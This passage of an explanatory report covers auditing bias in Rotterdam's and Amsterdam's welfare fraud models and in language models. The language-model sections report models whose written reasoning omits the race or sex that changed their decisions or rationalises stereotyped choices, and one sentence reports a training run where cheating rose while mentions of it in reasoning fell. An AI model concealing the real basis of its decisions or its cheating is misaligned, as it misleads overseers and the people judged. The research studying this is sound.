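- The code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city never ran it, although officials said they had run similar tests.

The training records also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model had little evidence about young people, yet the city's own ranking listed age as by far the most important input.

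Such a ranking does not show which ages the model scored as riskier. This is also hard to tell from the trees, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. For example, a question about children might come up only on the branch for women. The journalists had to run the model to find out how it treated different groups.

### Counting people and altering their records

They began by calculating what share of people with each characteristic the model placed in the top 10% of scores, which the city defined as high risk. If the model flagged 17% of parents, for example, parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

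They then tested what each characteristic did by itself. For sex, they made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran the model on both. The two methods gave different pictures:

| Characteristic | In the real records | When only that characteristic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being a parent | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
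| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Parents were flagged much more often than other people, but parenthood itself explains only a small part of this. Other facts associated with it, such as a past relationship, account for most of the rest. The model also added almost 0.02 to the average score for being a woman, but in this case other differences between men and women offset about half of the effect. In artificial records that imitated the originals, men were slightly more likely to be flagged, although changing a person's sex to female still raised the score. An auditor who only counted flags in those records would have missed the penalty for being a woman.

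Altered records can describe people who could not exist, as some did in Datta and colleagues' census test. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 rules linking the Rotterdam inputs and changed linked inputs together, so that no record described a parent with no children. Some unlikely combinations remained, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The artificial records mostly gave similar results.

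WIRED also started with a typical male recipient, ranked 16,815th from the low-risk end of the list, and changed his record in steps to that of "Sara", a single mother. Changing his sex moved him 4,542 places closer to an investigation. Adding two children, a recent break-up after a long relationship and trouble paying bills moved him another 7,360 places, past the point at which the city was likely to investigate. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, a problem that Shapley values address. The ranks are approximate because Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the ranking from the average and spread of the city's scores.

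None of this could show whether the flagged groups had broken the rules more often, because the labels were missing. The labels alone would not have been enough either, since some came from anonymous tips and from campaigns that targeted particular groups. They also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, after a critical outside review. It later decided that the Dutch language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

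### Why Amsterdam chose an explainable model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an *MIT Technology Review* investigation, quotes a city adviser who wanted to show residents that "we do good and we do fair".

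Smart Check would screen new welfare applications and mark those worth investigating, as caseworkers already did. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Its 15 inputs included a person's assets and any earlier benefits, but not sex, age, nationality or suspected proxies such as postcodes. The city's public description of the system, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, emphasises that staff could see which data had led to a label. An employee was to check each flagged application before a full investigation began, and knowing why the model had flagged it would help them do so.

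The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

### How Amsterdam tested and corrected the model

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. This gave Amsterdam what Rotterdam had withheld from the journalists, a record of the model's mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

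| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged (second row), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Among people who did not merit investigation, they were about 70% more likely to be flagged (third row). The gap is smaller on the city's measure because that measure divides by everyone in the group, and the figures imply that 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation, against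 53% of Dutch applicants. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between needing investigation and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

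Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction increased that difference. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, no better off. The Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients, had already called for the city to abandon the experiment.

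### The pilot and its end

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was little better at finding applications that merited investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

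Some of that reversal could be due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. But the team could not assure the city that the model did not discriminate. The team's manager wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

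Smart Check was far easier to interpret than Rotterdam's model. Journalists could see all 15 inputs and work out how the model would score an invented applicant. But the inputs did not include nationality or sex, so the model had no curve showing the effect of either. The evidence of bias came from counting mistakes by group before and during the pilot. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran Lighthouse Reports' tests themselves and returned the totals, which the journalists had to trust.

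Lighthouse Reports could partly explain the extra flags. The model was trained on cases in which more than half of the people merited investigation, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal was harder to explain, even with a readable model. The 15 inputs may have been related to nationality differently among the pilot's applicants than in the training data, but the model's curves could not reveal this because they show only how it uses the inputs.

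Amsterdam still states in the Algorithm Register that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and lists the system as out of use. Caseworkers have resumed the screening, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

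## Auditing language models for bias through their reasoning and internals

Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 inputs, and an auditor could check how each one affected the score. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text piece by piece, has no such list of inputs. An employer screening applicants with one gives it instructions, a job description and a résumé, and gets back a "yes" or "no", perhaps with reasons.

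An attribution method can treat every word of the résumé as an input, but the result is hard to use because most of the several hundred words mean little by themselves, and one fact about a person can appear in several places. If a first name, a pronoun and a sports team all indicate that an applicant is a woman, deleting any one of them may not change the model's output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had found the same problem with hiding one input at a time.

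The words that affect a model's decision may also be ones that nobody thought to check. Attributions worked in the study of hate speech detectors partly because the researchers already had a list of identity words. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Several models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

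Auditors can still test whether a detail changes a model's answer by comparing its answers to matched inputs, two copies of a text that differ only in that detail. The comparison doesn't show how the model got from the detail to the answer, or which details to test. Researchers have looked for that information in the reasoning a model writes and in the numbers it computes internally.

### Reasoning that leaves out a stereotype

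Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps are not guaranteed to include everything that affects the answer, though they look like a good explanation because they are in plain language and the model uses them when producing the answer. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, came from a record of the rules it had applied.

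Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with questions adapted from *BBQ* (2021), a hand-built dataset covering nine kinds of social bias. Many of its questions describe two people and ask something that can't be determined from the description, such as which of them is incompetent, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. In 2021, models answered at most 67.5% of these ambiguous questions correctly, and up to 77% of their errors matched a stereotype.

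*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Turpin's team added weak evidence about both people to each question, such as what they were doing or saying. A model could use this evidence to justify choosing either person. The team found that models could choose according to a stereotype and then present the weak evidence as their reason.

Matton and colleagues give an example of their own. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, then swapped the candidates' sexes and asked again:

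| | Older man, younger woman | Older woman, younger man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the older candidate | 26% | 70% |
| Chose the younger candidate | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations that mentioned traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that mentioned age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that mentioned sex | 0% | 0% |

The model chose the woman at least 70% of the time in both versions. Its reasons changed to suit the answer. In one explanation it preferred the younger woman for her problem-solving skills, and in another it preferred the older woman because her age suggested more experience.

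For 30 of the stereotype questions, they then measured how much each fact affected three models' answers and compared this with how often the models' explanations mentioned it. One question asked which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the model frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made the model more cautious, probably because of safety training. When social identity influences an answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the cause is therefore not always prejudice, and the researchers had to change the question to find out whether it was.

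### Searching for unstated biases

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes details that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style.
2. A language model writes two versions of each application that differ in one of those details.
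3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the detail is irrelevant, changed decisions should go in each direction about equally often, and a statistical test checks whether they do.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. The bias counts as unstated if the reasoning uses the detail as a justification in no more than 30% of them.

The second step is hard because a careless edit can change more than one thing. For a similar task, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses instructions specifying that changing the sex of "a gay man" gives "a gay woman", not a straight woman. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check the edits, and it rejected 42% of the proposed details.

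In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications that included a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The published figures imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against, so a single changed decision would have been weak evidence of which group the model favoured overall. The model used religion as a justification in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

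Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In both hiring and lending, five of them had an unstated bias towards women. Across all three tasks, every unstated bias about sex favoured women, and every one about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The method also found biases that nobody had listed in advance. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often for applicants with good English and 4.4 points more often for those who wrote formally. The bias towards good English might particularly interest an auditor, since proficiency in English can be a proxy for national origin.

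To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. But it can test only details that the first language model proposes, and it counts any discussion of a detail as disclosure, even a statement that the detail is irrelevant. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast noted some loan applicants' heritage and called it irrelevant to underwriting. The method can therefore miss heritage as an unstated bias even if it changed the decision.

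Comparing the reasoning with matched decisions shows whether someone reading only the reasoning would have been warned. Reading the reasoning alone can't show how much a detail affected the decision. Training can also make omissions from the reasoning more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's October 2026 account of a small training run in which words about cheating in a model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%.

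### Whether reasoning makes decisions fairer

Written reasoning can change a decision as well as explain it. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, ran three models with and without reasoning on census records, COMPAS data and credit card records. Each record had a matched copy with a different sex or race. These are the results for 41,404 pairs:

| | Same decision with reasoning | Different decisions with reasoning |
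| --- | --- | --- |
| Same decision without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different decisions without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 differences but created 3,508, which raised the share of pairs with different decisions from 1.7% to 8.6%. But the gap between groups' overall rates never changed by more than 3.5 points, and it grew about as often as it shrank. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in a group's rate, so an auditor who compared only the rates would have missed most of these changes.

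The models produced the same text every time they received the same input, so chance variation between runs cannot explain these differences. Some of them still may not reflect bias for or against either group, because a small change in wording can alter a long chain of reasoning. An auditor could estimate how often this happens by also changing a detail that should never matter, such as an application number.

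A model's reasoning sometimes reveals its bias. Pan and colleagues print a pair of census records for which a model's reasoning used openly gendered arguments. Such a passage is useful evidence for an auditor, but not finding one in other cases does little to show that the model is unbiased.

### Tracing bias through a network

Someone with a copy of the model can also examine the intermediate numbers it computes for each word. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a statistical method for this purpose. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The method separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest of the drug's effect. In a language model, the drug corresponds to a changed word and the aspirin to some part of the network.

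They used gender bias as their test case, so research on bias helped develop a general method of explanation. It suited the purpose because changing one word produces an effect that is easy to measure. They gave the language model GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and measured

bias ratio = P("he" comes next) / P("she" comes next)

The two probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

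To find out how much of this passes through one part of the network, the researchers ran the model on "man" and recorded that part's activity. They then ran it on "nurse" again, but gave that part the activity it had for "man":

indirect effect = (ratio for "nurse" with that part's activity from "man") / (ratio for "nurse") − 1

If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for instance, the indirect effect would be 0.5. The reverse experiment measures the direct effect by changing the word to "man" while holding the part at its activity for "nurse".

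A small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that pass information between words. In a related test with longer sentences, Vig and colleagues found that changing only 10 of these heads had as much effect as changing all 144. Most of the effect was in the middle layers. The effects were much smaller in an untrained network, so the bias came from training.

Earlier methods could find information about gender inside a network without showing that the network used it. Mediation analysis shows that a component affects the output, which a comparison of matched inputs cannot do. The comparison still comes first because it identifies the effect that mediation analysis traces. GPT-2's choice of pronoun was very different from a decision about a real person.

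### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Earlier studies had found that telling a language model not to discriminate removed almost all racial and gender bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks suspected these tests were too simple. They gave models real résumés, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a black or white man or woman, and included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple version of this test, four open-weight models selected black and white candidates for interviews at rates that differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

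The researchers then added the name Meta, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. The gap for one of the four, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told the models to select only the top 10% of candidates.

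The biases consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, and the cause remains unclear. An employer that relied on the simple test would have missed a gap in either direction.

The employer would not have learned of the bias from the model's reasoning either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. For example, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from government work would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that most of his experience was in government.

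### Removing the directions for race and sex

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models. At each layer, a model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over short invented texts about white people, did the same for texts about black people, and subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the difference to get a direction, u, along which the model's activity tends to vary with race. They found a direction for sex the same way.

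Whenever the model processes a word, the edit moves its activity, v, to a neutral point along each direction:

edited activity = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the activity's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so activity at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and activity at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. The part of the activity at right angles to the direction stays the same.

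With the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between the colleges, although the invented texts had signalled race by other means. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the colleges and were not just responding to, say, prestige. Comparing results for the two versions of the résumé could not have distinguished between these explanations.

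The edit had other effects too. The table gives each model's average interview rate in the realistic setting and its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge:

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
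| Gemma 3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. That is hard to accept for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. If half the candidates are black and half white, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower rate lifts the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made the model less strict, so an employer using such an edit should check the overall interview rate as well as the gap.

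The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial system rarely has. And someone must choose in advance which attributes to look for. The researchers looked for race and sex, so their edit would not necessarily remove a bias about age or disability.

### Sparse autoencoders and clinical notes

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity into thousands of features without anyone choosing them beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity from a large set of fixed patterns, using only a few at a time:

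activity ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... + b

Each w is a feature's pattern, each z measures how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most z values are zero for any given word, so people can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this method to two Gemma 2 models reading hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In both models, the feature that best predicted whether a patient was black or white responded to phrases such as "African American" and to mentions of cocaine use. In the smaller model, it also responded to mentions of gunshot wounds and incarceration. Unlike testing with matched inputs, this method revealed these associations without anyone having to suspect them first.

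The features need careful interpretation. A public database labelled one as being about vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels based on medical text.

They then increased the feature's activity and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' reasoning mentioned race as a factor.

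These large effects may overstate the role of race. The feature also responded to violence and drug use, so increasing it may have suggested those things directly. The researchers also chose how much to increase it partly by how often doing so produced a "yes". The experiment shows that the feature affects the answer, but it doesn't show how a patient's race would affect the answer in practice.

Switching the feature off worked well on a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients it invented were black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%.

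On more realistic tasks, the models judged hospital notes and pain cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. How strongly they leaned towards "yes" differed by race in all five tests. Switching off every feature the researchers had linked to race changed that leaning by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap between races in four of the five tests.

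Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they used the whole average difference between groups and edited every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features from one layer. However, removing features from five layers did not help, and the two studies used different tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be mixed with medical information. For example, high blood pressure in pregnancy is more common among black patients, and the feature for black patients responded to it. An auditor who finds that a medical feature affected a decision would still have to work out whether the model was using it as a symptom or as a proxy for race.
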